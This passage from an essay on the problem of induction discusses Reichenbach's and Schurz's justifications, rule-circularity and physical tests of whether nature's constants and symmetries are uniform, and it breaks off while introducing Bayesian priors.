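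- When something does count against it, does she defend it with claims that other people can check, and does she accept what they find?

Einstein's reply to Miller meets Popper's standard. He accepted that Miller's result would refute him if it were correct, and he gave technical reasons for doubting it that other physicists could examine. Norton considers the concession rather empty because Einstein was so sure that Miller was wrong. But a person can be very sure and still be willing to change his mind. If Einstein had given Miller's result a prior probability of zero, no evidence could have persuaded him.

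Cíntora's creationist fails because he has decided beforehand that nothing will count against Genesis. Another creationist might believe that the earth is 6,000 years old but agree that a longer unbroken record of tree rings would change her mind. She would be mistaken but not yet dogmatic. Researchers in Germany have assembled such a record, covering more than 12,000 years. If she now suggests that trees used to grow two rings a year, people can check that claim too. If she responds to each failure with a new excuse and never loses any confidence, it is reasonable to call her belief a dogma, even though there is no exact point at which it turns into one.

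The first question is harder to answer about very general assumptions. A scientist who expects nature to be orderly may be unable to say what would change her mind, because she can always keep looking for a hidden cause. But she may not have thought of an objection, which is different from refusing to listen to one. It is more useful to look at what she does with narrower versions of the assumption. Many physicists once assumed that every event has a cause that fixes exactly what will happen. Most of them dropped this assumption in the 1920s, when quantum mechanics gave them only probabilities for events such as the decay of an atom, but they kept looking for laws.

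## The view that induction is the best bet whether or not nature is orderly

Popper could not tell the engineer why she should rely on the best tested theory. Hans Reichenbach thought he could give her a reason without assuming that nature is orderly. He agreed with Hume that nobody can show that an inductive conclusion is true. But he argued that induction will succeed if any method can, so someone who has to make predictions loses nothing by using it.

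### Reichenbach's wager

In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from a 1938 book, Reichenbach imagined a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. The operation is justified even though it may fail. In *The Rise of Scientific Philosophy* (1951), he compared people who use induction to a fisherman who casts his net in an unexplored part of the ocean. The fisherman does not know whether he will catch anything, but he knows that he has to cast the net if he wants fish. Reichenbach therefore rejected P8 of Hume's argument. He thought an inference is justified if making it is our best way of getting what we want.

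The physician has learned from experience that only an operation could help, and the fisherman has learned about nets in the same way. Reichenbach saw that his case for induction could not rely on experience like this. It has five steps:

1. The aim of induction is to find series of events in which the frequency of some feature approaches a limit. For example, the share of days that are wet may settle ever closer to 0.3. A law without exceptions is the special case in which every event has the feature and the limit is 1.
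2. The straight rule is to posit that the limit equals the frequency so far. If m of the first n days were wet, the rule gives m/n, and we revise this figure as n grows. After 310 wet days in 1,000, it gives 0.31.
3. Suppose that there is a limit, p. By the definition of a limit, for any margin ε, however small, there is a number N such that |m/n − p| < ε for every n ≥ N. From the Nth day on, the rule's answers are therefore always within ε of the truth.
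4. If there is no limit, no method can find one.
5. So the straight rule will find the limit if any method can.

The third step requires no assumption about nature because it only spells out what a limit is. Charles Peirce had claimed something similar for science as a whole, but Reichenbach proved it for one precise rule.

Reichenbach called the rule's answers posits, meaning that we treat them as true the way a gambler backs a horse. He thought most people also believe their predictions will succeed. He admitted that philosophers cannot justify this belief but saw no reason to discourage it, since it leads people to act as the argument recommends.

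A posit is blind if we have no estimate of how reliable it is. Pincock describes an example from Reichenbach in which copper and iron melt when they are hot enough, but every sample of carbon has stayed solid. The straight rule implies, from the carbon samples alone, that carbon will never melt. Applied to substances in general, it implies that carbon probably will, since nearly all the others have. Scientists trust the wider induction, and carbon does melt under high pressure. They can use the wider posit to judge the narrower one, but the wider posit is itself blind. Reichenbach concluded that scientific knowledge as a whole is a blind posit.

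Russell objected in 1944 that a tool for predicting the future is no better than astrology unless the future turns out as it predicts. Reichenbach could answer that astrologers cannot prove that their method will find the limit if there is one. But his proof does not show that science will do any better than astrology tomorrow.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee. Instead of m/n, one could posit

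m/n + cₙ

where cₙ is any correction that shrinks to zero as n grows. Someone could even say 0.9 for the first million days, whatever the weather, and follow the straight rule after that. She would find the limit too. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, draws the consequence, which Salmon had noticed in 1957, that if long-run success were enough to justify a prediction, it would justify any prediction at any time.

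According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reichenbach had two replies. He said the straight rule is simpler to use and involves the smallest risk. He also thought the choice of rule mattered little, because all the rules lead to the same limit in the end. But people have to act long before then. A record of 310 wet days in 1,000 is compatible with any limit from 0 to 1, and the proof gives no value for N. Our engineer therefore has no reason to trust today's figure.

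Formal learning theory, which philosophers such as Kevin Kelly and Oliver Schulte developed, tries to choose between such rules by adding further aims, such as reaching the truth with as few changes of mind as possible. Suppose we want to know whether all ravens are black. If we say they are until we see one that isn't, we will change our minds at most once. Someone who starts by saying that some raven is not black must eventually switch if she sees only black ones, because otherwise she could never reach the truth if all ravens are black. If a white raven then turns up, she must switch back. The usual generalisation therefore does best by this standard, even if ravens are not uniform. However, this does not make the next raven any more likely to be black, and the result depends on which possibilities we take seriously at the start.

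A more damaging objection is that prediction can succeed even when an event's frequency has no limit. If a place has one wet day, then two dry days, four wet, eight dry, and so on, the share of wet days swings for ever between about one third and two thirds, so the straight rule never settles on an answer. But anyone who notices the doubling can predict the weather perfectly. A soothsayer who could see the future might also succeed in a world with no pattern.

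Reichenbach replied that if a soothsayer keeps being right, his successes form a series with a limit, and induction will find that limit. We would still need induction to tell a real soothsayer from a fraud. This is a good reply, but it shows only that induction can recognise a better method, not that it can do as well as that method. Reichenbach never showed how one rule could predict both the weather and the soothsayer's success.

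### Betting on methods

Gerhard Schurz has tried to finish the argument with meta-induction, which applies induction to the track records of competing prediction methods. To use it on a soothsayer, you only have to hear his predictions and record how they turn out, even if you don't understand how he makes them.

Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, sets this out as a prediction game. Each round has an event with a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one. Before the event, each of m methods makes a prediction, also between 0 and 1. The meta-inductivist sees these predictions before making her own. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction was, for example by its distance from the event's value. A method's score is 1 minus its loss, so by that measure a prediction of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the day is wet and 0.2 if it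 is dry. A method's success rate is its average score so far.

Schurz (2023) points out in *In Search for Optimal Methods* that copying whichever method has done best can fail, because a rival method could predict badly whenever somebody copies it. Sterkenburg describes a simpler case, in which one forecaster always predicts rain and another always predicts a dry day. If the meta-inductivist has to side with one of them each day, she could be wrong every time, even though one of the two must be right on at least half the days. She scores 0.5 whatever the weather if she can predict 0.5 instead.

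She should therefore average the predictions, and give more weight to methods with better records. In the version that Schurz recommends, the weight of method i after n rounds is proportional to

exp(ηSᵢ), with η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1))

where Sᵢ is the method's total score so far and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that the pool contains science and nine rivals, and that after 1,000 rounds science has a success rate of 0.80 and each rival has 0.75. Then η is about 0.136, and science's lead of 50 points over each rival gives it about 99 per cent of the total weight. If the rivals have 0.79 each, the lead is only 10 points, and science gets about 30 per cent.

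Schurz uses theorems from machine learning to show that this strategy is optimal, whatever the sequence of events. In the long run, the meta-inductivist's success rate is at least as high as that of the best method in the pool. After n rounds, it is lower than the best method's by at most

1.77 × √(ln m / n)

For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, this is

1.77 × √(2.303 / 1,000) ≈ 0.085

If the best method has averaged 0.80, she has therefore averaged at least 0.715. A tighter bound, which Schurz gives in a note, reduces the maximum gap to 0.068. After 100,000 rounds the simpler formula gives a maximum gap of less than 0.009, but after 10 rounds it gives 0.85, which guarantees almost nothing. The number of methods affects the bound less than the number of rounds does. With a million methods instead of ten, the gap after 1,000 rounds would be at most about 0.21.

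The proof uses the sum of exp(ηSᵢ) over all the methods. This sum is at least as large as the best method's term, so it must grow quickly if any method does well. But in each round it can grow only about as fast as the methods' weighted average score allows. The theorem covers loss functions for which an average of predictions never does worse than those predictions do on average, so the meta-inductivist always scores at least that weighted average. Therefore, no method's success rate can stay far above hers.

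Suppose that the pool contains only science and a soothsayer. Over the first 100 rounds, science averages 0.7 and the soothsayer 0.9, which puts him 20 points ahead and gives him about 99 per cent of the weight. The meta-inductivist now predicts almost exactly what he does, even if nobody can explain his success. If he averages only 0.5 from then on, science will draw level after another 100 rounds and soon have most of the weight. Schurz likewise does not rule out religious prophecy in advance, but he thinks it lacks the record of success it would need.

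This is a real advance on Reichenbach. If nothing can predict the events, the meta-inductivist will do badly, but in the long run no worse than anyone else in the pool. She can therefore look for order without assuming that there is any. (David Wolpert, known for theorems about the limits of learning, disputes how much this proves.)

Sterkenburg thinks the bound also deals with Reichenbach's rival rules, because it excludes forecasters who can be wrong for as long as they like before they improve. I think it only partly does. Someone could follow Schurz's weights for 1,000 rounds and then predict whatever she liked for the next event. This would lower her success rate by at most about a thousandth, so her guarantee would be almost the same.

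Sterkenburg's own objection is that the theorem guarantees only that the meta-inductivist does nearly as well as the methods she has been following. People keep inventing new methods, so he argues that the guarantee must also hold for a growing pool. Schurz has proved a version that holds if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. This seems a mild condition, since nobody could follow an exponentially growing number of methods for long.

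### From the theorem to ordinary induction

Schurz's argument has two steps. The first is the mathematical case for meta-induction, which is a priori because it assumes nothing about the world. The theorem does not show which methods will do well, so it does not support science by itself. The second step is the empirical claim that methods using ordinary induction have so far had better records than guesswork, soothsaying and other alternatives. Someone who follows meta-induction therefore has reason to go on favouring those methods.

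Hume would have called it circular to rely on past success in this way. Schurz answers that the first step has already justified relying on track records, and did so without using induction. He does not claim to have shown in advance that induction is reliable, because there are possible worlds in which every method fails. His argument therefore does not meet BonJour's demand for a reason to think our inductive conclusions are likely to be true.

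Sterkenburg points out that the second step requires science to have more than a slightly better record. In the example above, science has a success rate of 0.80 and its nine rivals have 0.79, so science is the best method but gets only 30 per cent of the weight. If the rivals all predict rain and science predicts a dry day, the meta-inductivist will expect rain. Her prediction will match that of science only if science has been far more successful than everything else. Sterkenburg suspects that it may be too strong to claim this much success for science, though he accepts that science has done better than horoscopes.

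Sterkenburg also argues that even an overwhelming record would justify following science only for now. If some other method starts to do better next year, the meta-inductivist will switch to it. But he considers this an important result, since the practical question is usually whether to follow science today.

The philosopher Leah Henderson argued in 2023 that Schurz has not shown even this. A careful scientist and someone tossing a coin may make the same prediction, but the scientist's reasons do not justify the coin-tosser's method. Similarly, science may now agree with meta-induction, but the two would succeed for different reasons. Meta-induction succeeds by following whichever methods do well, while science, if it succeeds, does so because scientists have found patterns in the world.

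I think Henderson is right about the method, but I think this matters less for the prediction. Suppose I have good reason to accept whatever the meta-inductivist predicts, and I know that she will predict a dry day. Then I have good reason to expect a dry day, and it makes no difference that science predicts one too. But I have not yet justified the scientist's method of reaching that prediction, which is what Schurz set out to do.

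### From the next case to a general law

Scientists also make claims about much more than the next event. Sterkenburg remarks that the argument justifies science only for now, and Schurz thinks this combines two different complaints. One is that later evidence might overturn the justification, which is equally true of any scientific theory. The other is that the game deals only with the next round. Schurz takes this second complaint more seriously, and has tried to extend the argument to general claims.

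Schurz first allows games in which the methods predict events far in the future. Nobody can wait thousands of years for the results, so he also allows predictions of past events, provided nobody used those events to design the methods. For example, scientists can test methods of predicting ice ages, which come about every 100,000 years, against temperatures they infer from oxygen isotopes in old Greenland ice. Those inferences rely on induction too, but he thinks they can have a separate track record.

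He then looks for probabilities that do not depend on the order of the observations. If two of the three swans we have seen were white, it should not matter which one was not. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti called such probabilities exchangeable. Anyone who uses them assumes that a swan's place in the sequence makes no difference to its colour, which is a limited form of the uniformity principle.

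Schurz argues that track records can justify this assumption. The meta-inductivist's probabilities must be at least roughly exchangeable in many games, over different sequences and intervals. Her pool must also contain methods that would reveal a change. Suppose the chance of a tornado in each season is now 0.1 but will rise to 0.9 in 50 seasons. The straight rule will do well at predicting the next few seasons and badly at predicting distant ones. A method that always gives tornadoes a high probability will do the opposite. In games about distant seasons, the second method will gain weight, and the meta-inductivist's predictions for the near and distant future will differ. If the predictions never differ in this way, and nobody can practically do as well with probabilities that are not exchangeable, Schurz thinks the meta-inductivist may believe in the general pattern.

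Schurz accepts that this justifies only what he calls weak generalisations, those limited to periods over which we can test predictions. Biologists who say that all ravens are black may mean only the next 1,000 or 10,000 years, whereas chemists who say that salt dissolves in water mean that it always will. No track record can support the stronger claim over the weaker one, because both make the same predictions wherever we can check. Schurz suggests that we may prefer the stronger claim because it is simpler, but admits that this does not make it more likely to be true. To show that it is true, we would have to argue that a law of nature best explains what we have seen, and he regards such arguments as harder to justify than induction.

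Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, argues that even weak generalisations are problematic. He first objects that we need to know which methods count as ordinary induction before we can check their record. Schurz and Thorn had suggested that we could identify these methods using Norton's local facts. Bakshi replies that Norton's theory conflicts with theirs, because it counts Marie Curie's inference about radium chloride as good even though the inference had no long record of success.

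Sterkenburg's simpler answer is to treat science as a single method and compare it with non-scientific ones. The distinction is vague, but most people can apply it in clear cases, such as telling a weather forecast from a horoscope.

Bakshi's second objection is harder to answer. For any method we use, there is another that has made exactly the same predictions so far but will make a different one tomorrow. Because the two have the same record, the meta-inductivist gives them the same weight. If science gives a probability of 1 to rain tomorrow, its rival gives 0, and these are the only two methods, the meta-inductivist will give 0.5. This is Goodman's puzzle about green and grue, applied to methods. Testing predictions over longer periods of the past does not help, because the rival passes every test that science passes.

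Schurz would leave such rivals out of the pool because they are needlessly complex. Bakshi objects that this amounts to assuming the world does not follow the more complex pattern, when Schurz had promised to assume nothing about the world. I think Bakshi is right, because leaving a method out has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero in Keynes's formula.

The rivals may do less harm than Bakshi suggests, but that depends on which ones are in the pool. Suppose the pool contains a thousand of them, one for each of the next thousand days, and each agrees with science until its day comes. Only one of them disagrees with science about tomorrow, so the meta-inductivist will predict almost exactly what science does. But the pool could instead contain a thousand rivals that all disagree with science about tomorrow and with one another about the day after. Schurz's theorem applies equally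 to both pools, so it gives the meta-inductivist no reason to choose one over the other.

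## Whether the assumptions can be tested after all

Schurz tried to justify induction without assuming anything about the world, but could not rule out rival methods that agree with science until tomorrow and then diverge. Many people would answer Hume more simply that induction has worked very well so far. Hume thought this was circular because it uses induction to support induction. Some philosophers agree, but deny that this kind of circularity is a problem.

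### Induction's own record

An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is among its premises, or if nobody could have a reason to accept one of the premises without already accepting the conclusion. Suppose I argue that my ring is a real diamond because it came from a shop that sells only real diamonds. If my only evidence about the shop is that it sold me a real diamond, my argument doesn't support its conclusion.

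A rule-circular argument has a different structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that uses this rule, R: if most observed Fs have been Gs, infer that most Fs are Gs.

- Most inferences that followed R have been successful.
- Therefore, most inferences that follow R are successful.

The premise is only about what has happened so far, so a sceptic could accept it. But the step from the premise to the conclusion requires R.

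The American philosopher James Van Cleve defended this kind of argument in 1984. As an externalist, he held that people can gain knowledge by using a reliable rule even if they don't know that it is reliable. A small child can remember where the biscuits are without having any view about memory. Similarly, if R is reliable, someone who applies it to the record of past successes will end with a justified belief that R is reliable.

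Lange describes another defence, that we can ask only that a fundamental form of reasoning endorse itself. This is true even of deduction. In an 1895 story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts that p is true and that p implies q, but will not infer q. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that if p is true and p implies q, then q is true. The tortoise still won't infer q, however many such premises he accepts, because nobody can argue him into using a rule he refuses to use.

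The trouble is that bad rules can also support themselves. The counter-inductive rule is to infer, from the fact that most observed As have been Bs, that it is not the case that most As are Bs. Someone who followed it would expect most bread not to nourish her, and she would keep being wrong. She could then reason as follows:

- Most counter-inductive inferences have been unsuccessful.
- Therefore, it is not the case that most counter-inductive inferences are unsuccessful.

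She would conclude that many of them succeed. Salmon used this example in 1963 against the claim that rule-circular arguments can justify induction.

The British philosopher David Papineau replied in 1992 that the argument for induction is "not supposed to do very much". He meant it only as a check that people who already use induction can consistently believe induction is reliable, and did not expect it to persuade a sceptic or a counter-inductivist.

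This check is less trivial than it sounds, because induction could have failed it. If most of our inductive inferences had gone wrong, induction would have led us to conclude that it was unreliable. The counter-inductive rule, by contrast, leads people to trust it when it has been failing and to distrust it when it has been succeeding.

But rivals like those Bakshi described pass the check as easily as induction does. One is to use R until midnight tonight and the counter-inductive rule after that, which has the same record as R so far. If we apply this rule to its own record this evening, we conclude that it will keep succeeding, so we should expect bread to stop nourishing us tomorrow. Van Cleve could say that only people who use the reliable rule are justified, but we cannot tell from the record which rule that is.

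### Slow change and constant laws

Scientists may still be able to test more specific kinds of uniformity. In *Principles of Geology* (1830–33), Charles Lyell explained the earth's history by causes that still operate today, and geologists later learned to separate two of these kinds of uniformity. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in a 1965 paper, and again in *Time's Arrow, Time's Cycle* (1987), that Lyell's uniformity mixed claims about the earth with assumptions about method.

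Lyell claimed that geological change had always been slow and steady. Gould regarded this as an ordinary hypothesis, and the evidence turned out to contradict it. In 1923 the American geologist J Harlen Bretz proposed that a gigantic flood had cut the deep, dry channels of eastern Washington. Most geologists resisted this for decades, partly because it reminded them of earlier theories about Noah's flood. They eventually agreed that an ice dam had repeatedly failed, each time releasing the water of a huge lake in what is now Montana.

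Lyell also assumed that the laws of nature have been the same at all times and places. The flood is consistent with this, since the same laws apply to water bursting a dam and water trickling down a hillside. Gould thought that geologists have to make this assumption before they start work, because nobody can observe the constancy of nature's laws at a rocky outcrop. He was right that geologists rely on it, but rocks can be used to test part of it. In 1976 the Soviet physicist Alexander Shlyakhter used rocks from a mine in Gabon to test whether part of physics was the same about two billion years ago.

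### A reactor in the rock

Shlyakhter's test concerned the fine-structure constant, α, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force:

α = e² / (4πε₀ħc) ≈ 1/137

Here e is the charge of the electron, ε₀ is the electric constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. The units cancel, so α is a pure number, and a change in the metre or the second could not explain a change in it. The value of α affects which colours of light atoms absorb and how much energy it takes to hold a nucleus together.

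In 1972 French scientists found that uranium from the Oklo mine contained unusually little uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors use as fuel. According to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), this isotope made up 3.7 per cent of natural uranium about two billion years ago, compared with about 0.7 per cent now. That was enough for a chain reaction, and the deposit had operated as a natural reactor for a few hundred thousand years.

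The reactor left a record of α in its samarium. The isotope samarium-149 absorbs slow neutrons extremely well because it has a resonance at only 0.0973 electronvolts, an energy at which absorption is especially likely, so the reactor used up most of it. *Constancy of the Constants of Nature* gives the ratio of samarium-149 to samarium-147 at Oklo as 0.02, compared with 0.9 in ordinary samarium.

The resonance is at such a low energy because much larger nuclear energies almost cancel. A small change in α would upset this balance and shift the resonance by roughly a million electronvolts times the fractional change in α. If α had differed by one part in ten million, the shift would have been about

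1,000,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.1 electronvolts

which is as large as the resonance energy itself. The samarium would then have absorbed neutrons at a different rate, and the ratio in the rock would be different today.

From the measured ratios, Damour and Dyson (1996), in *The Oklo bound on the time variation of the fine-structure constant revisited*, calculated with 95 per cent confidence that

−0.9 × 10⁻⁷ < (α then − α now) / α < 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

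The fine-structure constant, α, has changed by no more than about one part in eight million since the reactor was running. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* cites a later analysis that limits the fractional change to between −1.1 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁸.

These calculations depend on what the reactor was like. Damour and Dyson had to allow for great uncertainty in its temperature, which affects the neutrons' energies. One later group found a change in α, but *The Constancy of the Constants of Nature* (2011) traces their result to a model that treated the reactor as infinitely large. A reactor of finite size could not have sustained a chain reaction under the same conditions. In *Natural Nuclear Reactor Oklo and Variation of Fundamental Constants*, Petrov, Nazarov and colleagues (2005) simulated one zone of the reactor in detail and found no change. Duhem said physicists can always blame an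 auxiliary assumption, and here they did, but it was one that other people could check.

A deeper assumption is that other constants have not changed. The resonance also depends on the ratio of quark masses to the energy scale of the strong force, which binds quarks together. *Searching for variations in the fine-structure constant and the proton-to-electron mass ratio* (2012) argues that the Oklo data cannot limit α at all without the "wholly unjustified assumption" that this ratio has stayed the same. If α and the ratio had both changed, one effect could have hidden the other.

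### Light from quasars

Astronomers can look further back by studying quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies. Gas between a quasar and the earth absorbs its light at particular wavelengths. If α was different in that gas, some of these wavelengths will have shifted more than others. Astronomers can check for this by comparing the pattern with the one they find in laboratories.

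In 1999 a group led by the astronomer John Webb reported that billions of years ago α was lower by about one part in 100,000, based on observations at the Keck telescope in Hawaii. Data from the Very Large Telescope in Chile later suggested that it had been slightly higher. The group concluded that α varies across the sky, increasing in one direction and decreasing in the opposite direction. Bronnikov, Ivashchuk and Khruschov (2025), in *The fine structure constant*, give the group's confidence as 4.1 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 tries, and call this the only positive result so far.

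The two telescopes see mostly different parts of the sky, so a difference between instruments could look like a difference between directions. According to *Fundamental constants* (2024), the spectrographs were not designed for such a delicate measurement. A large survey meant to check the result included no target near the northern end of the supposed pattern. In *A sub-ppm upper limit on the cosmological variations*, Muller, Beelen and colleagues (2025) consider instrument errors the most likely explanation, but Webb's group still defends its claim.

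Webb, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Mystery of Alpha and the Isotopes*, show how much a test of whether α, the fine-structure constant, varies can depend on an assumption about isotopes. They compared two neighbouring regions of gas in front of one quasar. If the magnesium in both regions has the same mixture of isotopes as on earth, α differs between them by seven standard deviations. If only one region has the earth's mixture and the other has no heavy isotopes, the difference falls to two standard deviations, which is weak evidence. An astronomer can therefore maintain that α is constant by assuming that the isotope mixture differs between the regions.

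An analysis meant to test whether α is constant can even include the assumption that it is. *Convergence properties of fine structure constant measurements using quasar absorption systems* (2024) reports that a 2022 analysis of the same quasar kept the change in α fixed at zero until the model of the gas was complete. This could bias the result towards no change.

Muller and colleagues avoided many of these problems by using radio waves. They compared signals from water and from methylidyne, a molecule of one carbon and one hydrogen atom, in two galaxies that we see as they were when the universe was about half its present age. If the constants had changed, the two molecules would appear to move at slightly different speeds:

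δv / c = 1.6 × Δα/α + 0.8 × Δμ/μ

Here δv is the apparent difference in speed, c is the speed of light, and μ is the proton's mass divided by the electron's mass. One measurement cannot determine two unknowns, so the astronomers used earlier limits on changes in μ in the same galaxies. They also had to assume that the two molecules were moving together.

They concluded that α differed from its present value by less than 0.55 parts per million in one galaxy and 1.5 in the other, at a confidence of three standard deviations. Each galaxy lies within about 40 degrees of one end of the pattern Webb's group reported. If α varied by 8 parts per million at the ends, as the group had estimated, it should differ by at least 6 parts per million in these galaxies, which is hard to reconcile with the new limits.

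### Clocks that would disagree

The tightest limits on how fast α is changing come from atomic clocks, which keep a laser at the frequency that makes an atom jump from one state to another. In *Improved limits on the coupling of ultralight bosonic dark matter to photons*, Filzinger, Dörscher and colleagues (2023) compared two such frequencies in ytterbium ions, using measurements from 2016 to 2022. Any fractional change in α should change the ratio of the two frequencies by about seven times as much. They found a fractional change in α of (1.8 ± 2.5) × 10⁻¹⁹ per year, which is consistent with no change. *The 229Th Isomer* (2026), a review from June 2026, still gives this as the current limit.

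In September 2026, Lide, Hardin and Sanner (2026), in *Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts*, added a measurement from a separate clock in Colorado. With the earlier German data, it gave a change in the ratio of (−1.7 ± 1.9) × 10⁻¹⁸ per year. To find the change in α, they divided by the calculated sensitivity:

(−1.7 ± 1.9) × 10⁻¹⁸ / −6.95 ≈ (2.4 ± 2.7) × 10⁻¹⁹ per year

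Even if this change were real and had continued steadily since the big bang, it would add up to only about three parts in a billion. The result is slightly less precise than the one from 2023, but it no longer depends on one laboratory.

The physicists relied on atomic theory to calculate the figure of 6.95. To compare the two laboratories, Lide and colleagues also assumed that the ion's polarizabilities, which describe how it responds to an electric field, are the same everywhere and at all times.

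Nuclear clocks may eventually do better. Toscani De Col, Riebner and colleagues (2026), in *A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop*, locked a laser to a jump inside the thorium nucleus. Large energies nearly cancel in that jump, as they do in samarium, so the clock may be 10,000 or more times as sensitive to α as an ordinary atomic clock. If the figure is 10,000, their 23-hour run puts the change in α at (2 ± 4) × 10⁻¹⁸ per day. That is still thousands of times less precise than the ytterbium result when both are expressed per year. Nobody can yet calculate the sensitivity exactly, and *Colloquium* (2026) describes an estimate of about 8,200 that assumed the density of the nucleus was constant.

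### Mirror symmetry

Apart from Webb's disputed claim, all these tests are consistent with a constant α. In 1957, physicists very quickly gave up another uniformity they cared about, which suggests that they don't always explain away evidence against such assumptions.

Physicists had assumed that the laws of nature do not distinguish left from right, so the mirror image of any physical process could also happen. In 1956 the theorists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang were trying to explain why two particles seemed identical except in the way they decayed. They noticed that nobody had tested mirror symmetry for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity.

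The physicist Chien-Shiung Wu and a team at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington tested the assumption that the mirror image of any physical process can also occur in nature. They cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up the spins of its nuclei with a magnetic field. When the nuclei were spinning anticlockwise, as seen from above, more electrons came out downwards than upwards. In a mirror on the wall, the nuclei would appear to spin clockwise, but the electrons would still go mostly downwards. When the team reversed the field so that the real nuclei spun clockwise, the electrons went mostly upwards. The process in the mirror therefore doesn't occur in nature.

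Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had been ready to bet a large sum that the experiment would show no such difference. He accepted the result within days, after another group confirmed it with different particles. Many physicists then hoped that the symmetry would hold if one also swapped matter for antimatter. In 1964 James Cronin and Val Fitch found that some decays broke this combined symmetry too.

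Wu's result shows that a very general assumption about nature can be tested and found false. But her team still assumed that cobalt nuclei behave the same way from one day to the next. Without that assumption, they would have had no reason to attribute the change in the electrons' direction to the direction of the spin.

### Determinism

The status of determinism is less clear. Determinism is the claim that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Half of any sample of radium-226 decays in about 1,600 years, but quantum mechanics does not predict when a particular atom will decay. As far as anyone can tell, the atoms that decay today were no different from the rest.

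A determinist can say that there is a difference we have not found. In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm worked out a theory of this kind, in which particles always have exact positions and a wave guides them. In his theory, we cannot predict the outcome only because we do not know exactly where the particles started. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the equations of quantum mechanics fix everything and that every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the world. Both theories make the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics in every experiment that anyone has been able to carry out.

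Experiments have nevertheless excluded some forms of determinism. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that no theory without faster-than-light influences can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics, if measurements have single outcomes and experimenters can choose what to measure independently of the particles. Later experiments agreed with quantum mechanics. Bohm's theory survives because it includes faster-than-light influences, and Everett's because its measurements do not have single outcomes.

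Evidence removed the main reason for believing in determinism, the success of Newton's physics, but did not prove determinism false. As with Euclid's geometry, anyone who wants to keep it can do so by accepting complications elsewhere in physics. Wu's experiment made mirror symmetry much harder to defend.

### Whether science excludes miracles by definition

Scientists also look for natural causes and do not appeal to gods or spirits. Many people describe this as a rule of science. In 2005 a federal judge in Pennsylvania called it a ground rule when he decided that a school district's biology lessons could not present intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer. If scientists lay this rule down in advance, their critics can fairly call it a dogma.

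The philosophers Maarten Boudry, Stefaan Blancke and Johan Braeckman argued against this description in *How Not to Attack Intelligent Design Creationism* (2010). On their view, scientists rely on natural causes because natural explanations have a long record of success and supernatural ones of failure. This conclusion comes from experience, and enough evidence could overturn it. It is also a better reply to creationists, because if scientists could accept only natural explanations, we could learn nothing about the world from the fact that they always reached one.

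Scientists have tested some supernatural claims. In 2006 the American cardiologist Herbert Benson and his colleagues published a study of 1,802 heart-bypass patients. They told two groups that strangers might or might not pray for them, and the strangers prayed for only one of those groups. Complications occurred in 52 per cent of that group and 51 per cent of the other. If prayer had halved the complications, and other hospitals had found the same, doctors would have had good reason to take it seriously.

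A believer may answer that God does not cooperate with experiments. That would explain the result, but it makes her claim untestable only by removing the prediction that patients would benefit. Boudry and his colleagues need only show that scientists reject testable supernatural claims because of the evidence and see no reason to adopt untestable ones.

Their argument uses induction, since it treats the past failure of supernatural explanations as evidence that future ones will fail. The case for relying on natural causes therefore depends on a basic presupposition of science, that induction is reliable, but the reliance on natural causes is not itself a basic presupposition.

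### What would still be untested

Even if physicists had tested every constant, symmetry and law in every place and period they could reach, and had found no exceptions, they would have assumed in each test that some other things stayed constant. They could test those assumptions too, as Muller and colleagues did when they took their limits on μ from other measurements. They could also add measurements that depend on α and μ in different proportions, just as two equations can determine two unknowns, but they would still be using current theory to calculate the proportions. They could make it less and less plausible that several changes always cancel, but they could never test everything at once to rule it out.

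They also would not have tested anything that had yet to happen. Norton would count the constancy of α as one of the facts that license particular inferences, and the evidence for it is excellent. But we would expect exactly the same evidence if α were going to change at midnight.

Physicists can measure α tomorrow and find out. By then, however, they will be relying on its value the day after. If U(u, t) means that scientists rely on assumption u at time t and have not yet tested it, the situation is that

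∀t ∃u U(u, t)

which says that at every time they rely on something they have not tested. As in Sober's point about presuppositions, it does not follow that there is some one claim about nature that they rely on at every time and never test.

If α does change at midnight, physicists' prediction that it would stay constant will have been false, though it may still have been reasonable. No experiment can supply a reason to treat past tests as a guide to the next case, or to give "constant" a higher prior probability than "constant until midnight".

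## Whether any learner can do without assumptions

Physicists give "constant" a higher prior than "constant until midnight", although no observation so far could distinguish the two. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out in some detail whether a person or a computer program could instead start with no preference and let the evidence decide. Three digits are enough to show the main difficulty.

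### Two ways of having no preference

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence. If H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence, the new probability of H is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is its overall probability. Keynes's formula for the probability of a generalisation is a special case.

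Suppose a machine is about to print three digits, each 0 or 1. Ada wants to be fair to all eight possible strings, so she gives each a prior of 1/8. The machine prints two 1s. Only 110 and 111 are still possible, and they had equal priors, so Ada thinks the chance that the third digit will be 1 is 1/2. If she treated longer strings the same way, she would still say 1/2 after a thousand 1s in a row.

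Ben assumes instead that the machine prints 1s with some fixed frequency, and gives equal weight to every frequency from 0 to 1. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that someone with this prior who has seen k 1s in n digits should give the next 1 a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

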